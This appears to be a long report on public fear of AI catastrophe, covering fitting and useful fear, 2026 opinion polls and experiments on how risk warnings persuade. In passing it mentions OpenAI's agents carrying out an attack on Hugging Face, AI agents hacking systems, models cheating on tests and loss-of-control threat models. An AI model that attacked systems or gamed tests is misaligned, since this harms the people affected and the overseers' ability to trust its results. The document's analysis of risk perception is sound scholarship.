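Alarm includes fear, and a calculation about precautions can't settle how afraid anyone should be. Philosophers distinguish whether an emotion fits its object from whether it is good to have. *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* starts from the view that fear fits danger, understood as a probability of harm to something of value. Whether fear fits therefore depends on p and L in the earlier formula, while its usefulness depends largely on e and C.

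Fritz's *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety* uses an idea from the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, that an emotion can have the wrong shape or the wrong size. Terror of a harmless insect has the wrong shape, because there is no danger. If someone learns of a possible ecological disaster and feels only as anxious as she would if her niece might stub a toe, her anxiety is the wrong size. Fear can be fitting even when the probability is low. In one of Fritz's examples, a person has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing her most prized possessions and spending three months in solitary confinement, and some anxiety is obviously fitting. Fritz thinks some would still be fitting at 1 in 100,000.

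Converting the estimates into a yearly risk of death helps to judge how much fear of AI is warranted. If the risk over ten years is 5 per cent and the yearly risk h is constant, then (1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.95, so h is about 0.51 per cent, or 1 in 195. By comparison, a 40-year-old's risk of dying from any cause is roughly 0.2 per cent a year in the United States and lower in many other rich countries.

| Estimate, if the catastrophe kills everyone | Yearly risk | Compared with ordinary risk at 40 |
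|---|---|---|
| 10% in ten years (Hubinger's minimum) | 1.05% | 5 times as high |
| 5% in ten years | 0.51% | 2.5 times as high |
| 5% in a hundred years | 0.05% | a quarter |
| 0.12% by 2100 (the sceptics) | 0.0016% | less than a hundredth |

If AI had a 5 per cent chance of killing a 40-year-old within ten years, it would be her most likely cause of death by a wide margin, and it would be strange to feel nothing about it. But the 5 per cent estimate in the researchers' survey was not limited to the next ten years. Spread over a century, a 5 per cent risk is like others that people live with all the time. And an 80-year-old already has around a 5 per cent chance of dying each year, so even the ten-year risk would raise that by only about a tenth. These comparisons also leave out a large part of what there is to fear, because an AI catastrophe could kill a person's children too, who would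 normally outlive her.

Fear can be entirely fitting and still do no good. Fritz imagines someone whose relative has just had an operation that is equally likely to have cured or ruined him. The result will arrive in five minutes. Anxiety is fitting here, but it is unpleasant and can't change anything. Anxiety is useful when it makes people gather information or take care, which requires something they can affect, though not necessarily the danger itself. An investor can't prevent a stock-market crash, but worrying about one may lead her to spread her investments.

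Most people are somewhere between the investor and the relative. They can't align a superintelligence, though they can vote, choose where to work and decide whether to give money. One person's influence is tiny, but it may still be worth something when 8.2 billion lives are at risk. To take an invented figure, someone who cut a 5 per cent risk of everyone dying by a billionth of its size would save 0.4 of a life in expectation. The chance that she makes the difference is minute, as it is in Pascal's mugging. But if 100 million people each did as much, and their efforts added up, they would remove a tenth of the risk, whereas 100 million people paying the mugger would achieve nothing. A person can also do harm on the same small scale by supporting a policy that backfires.

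A few hours of worry may be enough to get someone to do what little she can. After that, more fear might still fit the danger, but it would mostly keep her awake. Advice not to dwell on AI can therefore be good even if the danger is severe, so it doesn't show that there is nothing to fear. A review of D'Arms and Jacobson's *Rational Sentimentalism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a similar error, the "moralistic fallacy", in which people treat moral objections to an emotion as evidence that it doesn't fit, such as concluding that a joke isn't funny because it is cruel. Campaigners can make the opposite mistake if they assume that a fear must be accurate because it gets people to act.

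Fritz argues that fitting anxiety is required, not just permitted, because if a slight twinge is too little for an ecological disaster, feeling nothing can hardly be better. There are so many possible disasters that nearly everyone falls short of this standard, and he thinks trying to meet it would be deeply imprudent. He also denies that a calm person must care less. If a drug took away all the waiting relative's anxiety for those five minutes, she would love the patient just as much.

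## What the public believes, and whether it worries too much or too little

Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI could threaten humanity, but hardly any mention it when asked to name the country's main problem. Anyone judging whether the public is too frightened or too calm has to account for both results.

### Polls since the September warnings

Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September 2026, in the week after Jacob Coxon's resignation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity: 17 per cent called it "almost certain", 20 per cent significant and 26 per cent moderate. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22 per cent saw a very small risk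 or none. His title overstates these answers, since someone who calls the risk moderate need not be terrified.

Quinnipiac University, which phones randomly generated numbers, got a higher figure. In its poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents. Misuse therefore worries more people than loss of control, the danger Coxon and Hubinger were warning about. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

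A month later the worry was still there. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) gives the share who saw a "high risk" of each consequence:

| Consequence of AI's growth | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
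| People can no longer make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans become extinct | 33% |

Public trust in AI companies and political parties to handle AI is low. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the October poll, 49 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI, the highest figure for any of the 13 issues listed. Yet about half of Public First's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and only 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. These views are compatible, because people can distrust a company's leaders in general and still believe them when they warn about their own product.

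People in other countries are generally more positive about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16 per cent of South Koreans. These surveys measured general feelings, so they don't show how many people in each country think AI could end humanity. Britons have grown more worried, as Americans have, judging by the title of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

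### How much the wording matters

Headlines based on these polls gave figures ranging from a third of Americans to nearly three quarters. Separating the strongest answers from the milder ones removes much of the difference.

| Pollster | What people were rating | Strong and milder answers | Strong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, September | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% (at least moderate) | 37% (significant or almost certain) |
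| Quinnipiac, September | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% (at least somewhat) | 38% (very concerned) |
| Ipsos, October | Risk of human extinction from AI's growth | not reported | 33% (high) |

Three pollsters with different questions and methods found that between 33 and 38 per cent of Americans give a strong answer. Roughly another third give a milder one, which could reflect a wide range of beliefs. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes Quinnipiac's 73 per cent as the share who believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is fair, but the risk they believe in may be very small. A person who puts it at 1 per cent can sensibly say she is somewhat concerned, and so could several of the sceptics in the forecasting studies.

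Asking people whether they are "concerned" about AI gives especially high figures. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. Within two weeks Rethink Priorities, a research organisation checking YouGov's results, asked 2,444 people how much they *worried* about AI's negative effects. It estimated that 72 per cent worried little or not at all. Answers also depend on the time limit in the question, and Public First set none. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 9 per cent thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 per cent thought it was within fifty.

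Surveys also find fewer optimists when they offer a middle option. Roser points out that when Pew let people say in June 2026 that they were equally concerned and excited about AI, 37 per cent did, and only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. When Ipsos made people choose whether AI was good or bad for society, 42 per cent chose good. Pessimists outnumber optimists in all five surveys he compares, so that finding is solid, but the size of the optimistic minority depends mostly on the answers offered.

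Roser left out polls that draw on panels anyone can join. He cites one in which 20 per cent of young Americans agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew recruited its respondents at random and got 3 per cent. Some people in open panels click carelessly to collect their reward, which inflates rare and extreme answers most. YouGov's panel is open, although the firm works hard to weed out bad respondents. If a tenth of a sample picked one of five options at random, they would add two percentage points to "almost certain".

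Even honest survey answers can reflect little thought. Around 1980 George Bishop and his colleagues reported that about a third of the people they surveyed in Cincinnati gave an opinion on the "Public Affairs Act", which did not exist. People try to be helpful, and they make up an answer from whatever comes to mind. AI does exist, and most people have heard of it, but someone who had never thought about extinction before the pollster called can still be counted in the 73 per cent, and may not think about it again.

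### What people name without a prompt

Open questions avoid part of this problem, because respondents have to think of the answer themselves. In July 2026 Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 American adults to name the country's most important problem, and they could give several answers. Twenty-eight per cent named the government or poor leadership, 12 per cent immigration and 11 per cent the cost of living. Less than half of 1 per cent, or at most five people, named the advance of computers or technology. The highest figure for technology in any month that year was 1 per cent, in April.

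Gallup finished those interviews on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked and long before Coxon resigned. The order of the public's concerns doesn't seem to have changed much in the autumn, however. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities at the end of October. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that another survey put living costs well ahead of AI. Senior congressional staff had expected this. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them in the spring for the three issues that would matter most to voters, 93 per cent chose inflation and 6 per cent chose AI or data centres.

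The same is true elsewhere. In 2025, Gallup asked people in 107 countries an open question about national problems, and the leading answers were the economy, work, governance and safety (*The World's Most Important Problem*, 2026).

People can mean what they tell pollsters about extinction and still not mention it when Gallup asks for "the most important problem facing this country today." In August 2025, for example, 55 per cent of the respondents in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) chose nuclear war as one of the three most likely causes of human extinction. Gallup's list for July 2026 has no entry for nuclear weapons, and only 2 per cent named war in general, but hardly anyone would conclude that Americans think nuclear weapons are harmless. People tend to answer Gallup's question with current concerns such as rent and politicians, so a danger that may arrive in ten years, or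 never, will not come up much. Some worry about AI may also be counted in other categories, such as jobs.

So low salience is weak evidence of what people believe, but better evidence of how ready they are to act. Protest turnout before the autumn also suggests that few were ready to act. When the campaign group PauseAI demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, a few dozen people came. In a discussion published by The Argument, an American magazine, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters. His colleague Lakshya Jain drew a comparison with abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* gave little idea of how strongly voters would react.

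### What people think is inside a chatbot, and what they expect from it

Many people picture AI working in a way that would make loss of control implausible. In 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked people what a tool like ChatGPT does when someone gives it a question. Forty-five per cent thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21 per cent thought it follows a script of prewritten replies. Only 28 per cent chose the right answer, that it predicts words from patterns it has learned. There were four options, so random guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time.

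If a chatbot followed a script, somebody would have written every line and the company could delete any dangerous ones it found, so harm would come from bad authors or bad users. Believing this may partly explain why more people fear misuse than autonomous agents, although nobody seems to have checked whether the people who believe it are the same ones who fear misuse more. Understanding the technology better wouldn't necessarily make people more afraid. People who think the danger is silly often argue that AI "only predicts the next word", and the experts who know most about training disagree with each other about the danger as much as anyone.

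Anthropic polled its own staff and a sample of American adults in August 2026 and published the results in October as *The AI expectations gap*. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but differed more about its future. Of the staff who responded, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public.

The staff work on the product and own shares in the company, which is a reason to trust their optimism less. Still, recent events support it. Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis about three months after the poll, and although there is no Nobel prize for mathematics, few prizewinning discoveries are harder. The public seems to understand today's AI fairly well but to expect less change than is likely. Someone with those views may worry a great deal about chatbots and jobs and still underestimate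 the chance that much more capable systems are coming, which is the first premise of the argument for catastrophe.

### Reasons to suspect too much fear

The psychologist Paul Slovic has studied since the 1970s why people fear some hazards more than deadlier ones. He found that two qualities explain much of the difference. People feel dread when a hazard seems uncontrollable, involuntary and able to kill many at once. They also fear what is new, invisible and poorly understood by science. In one of his comparisons, college students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts, who mostly went by expected deaths, ranked it twentieth.

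AI has nearly all of these qualities, so Slovic's work predicts that people will fear it more than its record of harm would justify. His work doesn't explain as well why Americans are gloomier about AI than people in most other countries, where it is at least as new and just as opaque. More local causes must be involved, perhaps distrust of the companies or anger about data centres. The public's view also has some merit, because an expert who counts past deaths will rate a technology as safe if its worst accident hasn't happened yet.

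Personal circumstances explain little about how worried people are. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs psychological studies, asked Americans about 16 concerns in October 2025. Its statistical model accounted for only 8 per cent of the variation in worry. Only being a woman and being spiritual predicted noticeably more worry, and both effects were very small.

News coverage may explain more. If an availability cascade is at work, concern should rise while people keep hearing about the danger and fall when they stop. The polls offer some support. In YouGov's polling, the share who were concerned fell from 46 per cent in April 2023, just after the open letter about GPT-4, to 43 per cent in November, when YouGov (2023) repeated the question. A survey with nearly the same wording, described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, found 36 per cent in late 2024. AI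 improved enormously over those 20 months, so concern should have grown if people were following the technology, but it fell as news coverage did. The strong answers did hold up between September and October 2026, but that is only a month, and AI was still very much in the news.

Fear can also make people ignore probability, which Sunstein calls probability neglect. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. To avoid a painful electric shock, they would typically pay $7 when the chance was 1 per cent and only $10 when it was 99 per cent. If people respond to the risk of extinction as participants did to the shock, someone told that the risk has fallen from 10 to 0.1 per cent may hardly feel better.

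The closest evidence about AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that the public's estimates of extinction risk fell nearly a millionfold when the format of the question changed. This suggests a problem worse than neglect, in that many people seem to have no probability in mind until a pollster asks for one, and then give a number that fits the answer format.

Science fiction may make a hostile AI easier to imagine without determining how seriously people take the idea, although critics often also blame it for the public's fears. Newspapers keep reprinting images from films, but if films determined what people fear most, rogue machines should rank first, and Americans rank human misuse well ahead of them. The risk they rate highest in the ABC News poll is hacking, which AI agents had done three months before the poll. Clearer Thinking found that people were least concerned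 about the suffering of AI systems, although films have told sad stories about robots for decades.

### Reasons to suspect too little

Normalcy bias is the tendency to assume that things will go on much as they always have, even when there are signs of danger. People caught in fires and floods often carry on with what they were doing, or ask others what is happening, before they leave. The low public expectations in Anthropic's survey might be an example, but sensible caution about technology companies' claims would produce the same poll results.

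Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70 per cent of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that only 27 per cent of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that workers underestimate the risk to themselves. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who expected fewer jobs would be right, and so would nine in ten of those who thought their own was safe. The 27 per cent is also seven points higher than a year earlier, so workers are not simply ignoring what is going on.

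Extinction would spare nobody, so a person who thinks AI has a serious chance of killing everyone has to think it has the same chance of killing her. A survey could ask half its sample how concerned they are that AI will kill all of humanity, and the other half how concerned they are that it will kill them and their families. If far fewer people in the second group were concerned, much of the concern in the first would be a way of commenting on the state of the world.

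People are also bad at feeling the difference between large numbers. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People seem to have pictured one oily bird and based their answer on that. Someone who reacts to "eight billion deaths" in this way will be about as upset as she would be by a bad plane crash, and she won't be moved by expected-loss calculations that justify a large effort to prevent even a small risk of extinction. None of the autumn polls varied the number of deaths, so we can only guess how far this applies to AI.

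The evidence points against the suspicion that helpful chatbots make people less worried about AI. In an earlier YouGov poll, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. In the survey from late 2024, concern was 36 per cent overall and 49 per cent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. Views of AI in the United States have also become more negative as its use has spread.

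This doesn't prove that using AI makes people worry. Users are probably younger and read more about technology, and young Americans think worse of AI anyway. In the ABC News poll, 65 per cent of those under 30 called it bad for society, against 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. A study that gave some people a chatbot for six months and asked others to wait would settle the question. The figures do show that not everyone who tries AI stops fearing it. People can like using AI and still distrust where it is going. In the same poll, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, while 57 per cent said it was bad for society.

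### Judging worry without knowing the true risk

People are well calibrated when the strength of their beliefs and fears about something matches how likely and how bad it is. One can check beliefs about rain by counting wet days, but fear of AI has to be judged against expert estimates, and the worried experts' estimate of the risk is more than a hundred times the sceptics'. A level of fear that fits one estimate is therefore far too high or too low for the other.

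Some answers look wrong on either estimate. The 17 per cent who think it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity are more confident than nearly every expert, apart from a few such as Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky. (Some of them may have meant only that there is almost certainly *some* risk, as the question can be read that way.) The view that there is no risk at all is also hard to defend. Nobody can say whether the large majority in between are right, but there are at least three ways to test whether they are worrying in a reasonable way without knowing the true probability.

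**Does worry respond to evidence?** Suppose the Hugging Face attack was twice as likely if AI is on course for catastrophe as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, someone who thought there was a 5 per cent chance that AI was on that course should now think 9.5 per cent, and someone who thought 50 per cent should now think 67. People can disagree widely both before and after the attack, but their estimates should all rise.

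Over three years of incidents and rapid progress in AI, concern that it could end humanity rose among American liberals but not among conservatives. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about this. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. The split may be quite new, since Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of politics on overall concern as late as October 2025. Its size also depends on the question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats but 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In Public First's poll, however, Trump and Harris voters were equally likely to choose "almost certain".

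President Trump has called the warnings a hoax, and many people adopt the views of politicians they like. That could make conservatives too calm or liberals too worried, or both. More charitably, the two groups may trust the people giving the warnings to different degrees, and so have reason to react differently. But that explanation fits reactions to Coxon's posts better than reactions to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI itself admitted.

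A fair test of whether public worry tracks the evidence would include good news. Newer models cheat less in some tests, and the trial with novices in a biology laboratory was mostly reassuring. If a group's worry rises after every incident but never falls after results like these, it isn't tracking the evidence, however dangerous AI actually is.

The public does better at ranking risks. Hacking and job losses are more likely than extinction, whatever its probability, and the October respondents ranked them above it. They gave extinction the lowest rating on the list, though ABC News called it "the most dire of consequences". In another YouGov survey, 41 per cent were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 84 per cent who were concerned about misinformation and 83 per cent about privacy.

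In the earlier YouGov poll, 70 per cent of Americans thought nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 62 per cent said the same of an act of God, 44 per cent of AI and 25 per cent of an alien invasion. The figure for aliens suggests that "somewhat likely" is a low bar, so the 44 per cent for AI may overstate how seriously people take the risk. It is also debatable whether nuclear weapons should rank above AI. Both the superforecasters and the experts in the 2022 tournament thought AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100. Nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, but it is hard to see how it would kill everyone.

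The public also seems too relaxed about mid-sized AI disasters. In early summer, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause a disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The public thought this only about half as likely as experts and superforecasters did, two groups that usually disagree but nearly agreed here. People who have heard a great deal about extinction may not have thought much about a long blackout or a cyberattack on hospitals.

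**Does worry match what people would give up?** People can tell a pollster they are very concerned without giving anything up. American agencies value a life at $10 million. By that measure, someone who would pay at most $100 to eliminate the danger is treating it as a 1-in-100,000 risk of death.

Few people have paid even that, but this doesn't show that they are insincere. One person's $100 would have almost no effect on the danger, and a person who believes in a 10 per cent risk can reasonably keep her money if she sees nothing useful to spend it on. The question has to be about a payment that everyone makes, such as a tax. A pollster could ask one group how much tax they would accept if the money reduced the risk of extinction over the next decade from 2 per cent to 1, and ask another group about a reduction from 2 per cent to 1.9. People whose worry depends at least partly on probability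 should offer far more for the first scheme, though perhaps not ten times as much, because budgets are limited. If both groups offered the same amount, their answers, like those about the birds, would not reflect the size of the benefit.

Existing polls come close to testing whether the public worries too much or too little only when they ask about slowing AI down. Most Americans support safety standards even if they slow progress, but the pollsters didn't tell respondents what they would lose with a slower pace, whether in wages, cheaper goods or timely cures for relatives.

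## What warnings do to the people who hear them

Few people read test results or incident reports about AI. Most hear about its risks through warnings from scientists, campaigners or worried employees. Researchers have started to measure whether these warnings change people's minds. Their experiments can show whether a warning makes people more worried, but not whether it makes their view of the risk more accurate, because nobody knows the true risk.

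### How far a warning changes people's minds

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard lecture on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the survey answers 89 people gave before and after the event. The respondents' mean estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly permanent, if companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

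| Knowledge of the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, even though 61 per cent of the audience didn't change their answer. The changes are approximate because people chose from seven ranges. Anyone who went from "40 to 60 per cent" to "60 to 80 per cent" counts as moving 20 points.

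This pattern is roughly what one would expect if people were responding to new arguments, since newcomers had the most to learn and experts had presumably heard the arguments before. It would also fit a practised speaker mostly swaying those who knew least. The newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with an average of 0.3 for the whole audience. That is a little worrying because an hour of discussion, though a good reason to change an estimate, is a poor reason to feel much surer of it when experts' estimates differ more than a hundredfold.

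The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of the people there aren't in the results. Soares, who gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, runs an institute that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Some people may have felt they ought to agree with him, although the survey was anonymous. No second audience heard a different talk for comparison. The survey ended that evening, and the effect may have worn off within a week.

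A written warning can also change opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. Their answers about AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times as likely if the average opinion had changed as if it hadn't. The change was therefore almost certainly real, but this figure doesn't measure its size. The result on losing control of AI, the danger the articles described, was inconclusive, possibly because the researchers used different questions before and after.

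In the main part of the experiment, another 718 people read neutral articles, some of which described AI in human terms, saying, for example, that models "think". The wording made little or no difference. A warning's content seems to matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms.

Neither study compared people randomly assigned to hear a warning with people who heard none. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford who published her results under her first name, did this with 1,200 Americans. One of her four groups was a control group, and the other three each read an article explaining that AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The first article covered only the risks, the second emphasised efforts to reduce them, and the third began with fear and ended with hope.

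The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Nine per cent of its readers called the risk extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most, but readers found it less credible than the hopeful article. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, though the difference could easily be due to chance. People were more supportive of the agency if they thought regulation would work. Johanna advises caution because she tested many things without firm hypotheses. There was also only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

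### Which warnings people find convincing

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI risk on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person repeatedly saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Extinction came last of the six themes, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

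This method produces only a ranking, so extinction could come last and still persuade many people. People are also poor judges of what would get them to act. In the accompanying focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The test also took place eleven months before a post about extinction drew 159 million views, which at least shows that the subject can get attention.

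Campaigners may persuade more people by describing a real incident than by quoting famous names. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which people turned a dial to register their reactions as they listened to a script. The July script cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. By August the full story of the attack on Hugging Face had come out, so the consultancy replaced the warnings with a simple account of what OpenAI's agents had done. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

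Engagious gives no figures and changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the story of the attack may not explain the whole result. Still, the result makes sense, because a chief executive may have other reasons to warn people, whereas the attack really happened. In July the participants had also supported all six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to frighten people to win support for some policies.

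### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think extinction warnings draw attention away from problems AI already causes, and so do harm even if people ignore the advice in them. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes the fullest case that treating extinction as a global priority draws attention away from surveillance, disinformation and lost jobs. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people copy one another in deciding what deserves attention. Laws written with superintelligence in mind may also make present problems worse. Restricting the release of open models might make a rogue AI less likely,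 but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. The authors, one of whom is a vice-president at Google, would still fund some research on unlikely catastrophes, much as governments spend a little on asteroids.

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) expect people to do harm with AI long before AI does harm by itself. They ask why anyone should trust a society to manage future AI if it won't deal with the risks it already faces. They also suspect that the rules proposed by industry leaders would increase those leaders' power.

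The claim about attention can be tested, at least for individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, a second read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between the groups that read them.

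The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of present harms | Effect in the first study to ask | Effect when repeated in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
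| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 result was clearly significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it was in the opposite direction from what the critics claim. The −0.42 result was borderline and did not recur. The correction matters because they registered 69 hypotheses, and if all of them had been false, about three or four would still have passed the usual 5 per cent test by luck. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

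This is strong evidence that a person who reads about extinction doesn't stop caring about biased algorithms. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. But the critics were mostly worried about institutions. Even if every reader cares about both dangers, a newspaper has only one front page and a committee can hold only so many hearings. Having people read five headlines once can't show how months of coverage would affect a committee's agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, also leaves open the effects on funding and regulation.

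The argument about institutions needs evidence too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each of its causal steps. For example, critics blame talk of extinction for the hype and investment that crowd out other concerns, but ChatGPT could have caused the investment, and the investment could have caused the worry. Legislators have also sometimes dealt with both catastrophic risks and present harms. In autumn 2025, California adopted a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and another on companion chatbots within about two weeks. A third bill may have failed for lack of time, but someone would have to identify it. Researchers could test the argument by counting hearings, grants and articles on present harms in the months before and after the surge of attention in September 2026.

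### Fear and the ability to act

Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly about smoking, disease and road accidents. According to the best-known theory, summarised in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, people who hear a warning weigh threat and efficacy. Threat depends on how serious the harm would be and how likely they are to suffer it, and efficacy depends on whether the recommended action works and whether they can take it. People who feel threatened but capable try to control the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated, while those who feel threatened and helpless try to control their fear instead, most easily by rejecting the message.

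*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from earlier experiments, covering 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations (d = 0.29) towards what the messages recommended, relative to a comparison group. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the frightened group is further in that direction than about 61 per cent of the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if the messages had no effect.

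| Type of message | Average effect (d) | Share of the comparison group behind the average frightened person |
|---|---|---|
| Says that people can act or that the action works | 0.43 | 67% |
| Doesn't say so | 0.21 | 58% |
| Recommends something to do once | 0.43 | 67% |
| Recommends something to do repeatedly | 0.21 | 58% |

Telling people what they can do is therefore associated with about twice the effect. The stronger version of the theory, that fear backfires on people who have been told nothing useful, doesn't hold up on average. These comparisons are between experiments that may also differ in other ways, and individual results vary widely. In a 2009 experiment on smoking, fear had no effect when the message gave little reassurance about quitting (−0.01) and a large effect when it gave more (0.81). But a 1987 study found one of its largest effects in the group that heard no reassurance.

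More frightening warnings are not always more effective. Across 21 samples that compared high fear with moderate fear, the difference in effect was −0.05, which is effectively zero, though the estimate is imprecise. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* reports that a more threatening article about Covid-19 did not strengthen people's intentions to follow the rules. But the article barely made readers feel more threatened, so the study was a weak test of whether more fear helps.

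Trippenbach and colleagues use terror management theory to partly explain why extinction messages did poorly. The theory holds that people defend themselves psychologically when something reminds them of death. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several of its predictions on the 89 samples in which the message mentioned death, and none held up. Such messages generally worked about as well as others, so people don't seem to reject a warning simply because it mentions death. A possible exception is messages that also asked people to give up something that made them feel good about themselves. Their average effect was slightly negative but could easily have been zero.

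It is harder to say how much of this applies to AI. About four fifths of the samples concerned health, where a person can usually protect herself, for example by quitting smoking or having a test. She can't protect herself from a misaligned superintelligence in this way. She can act only through companies or governments, so she must believe that other people will act too. Only 13 samples dealt with the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24.

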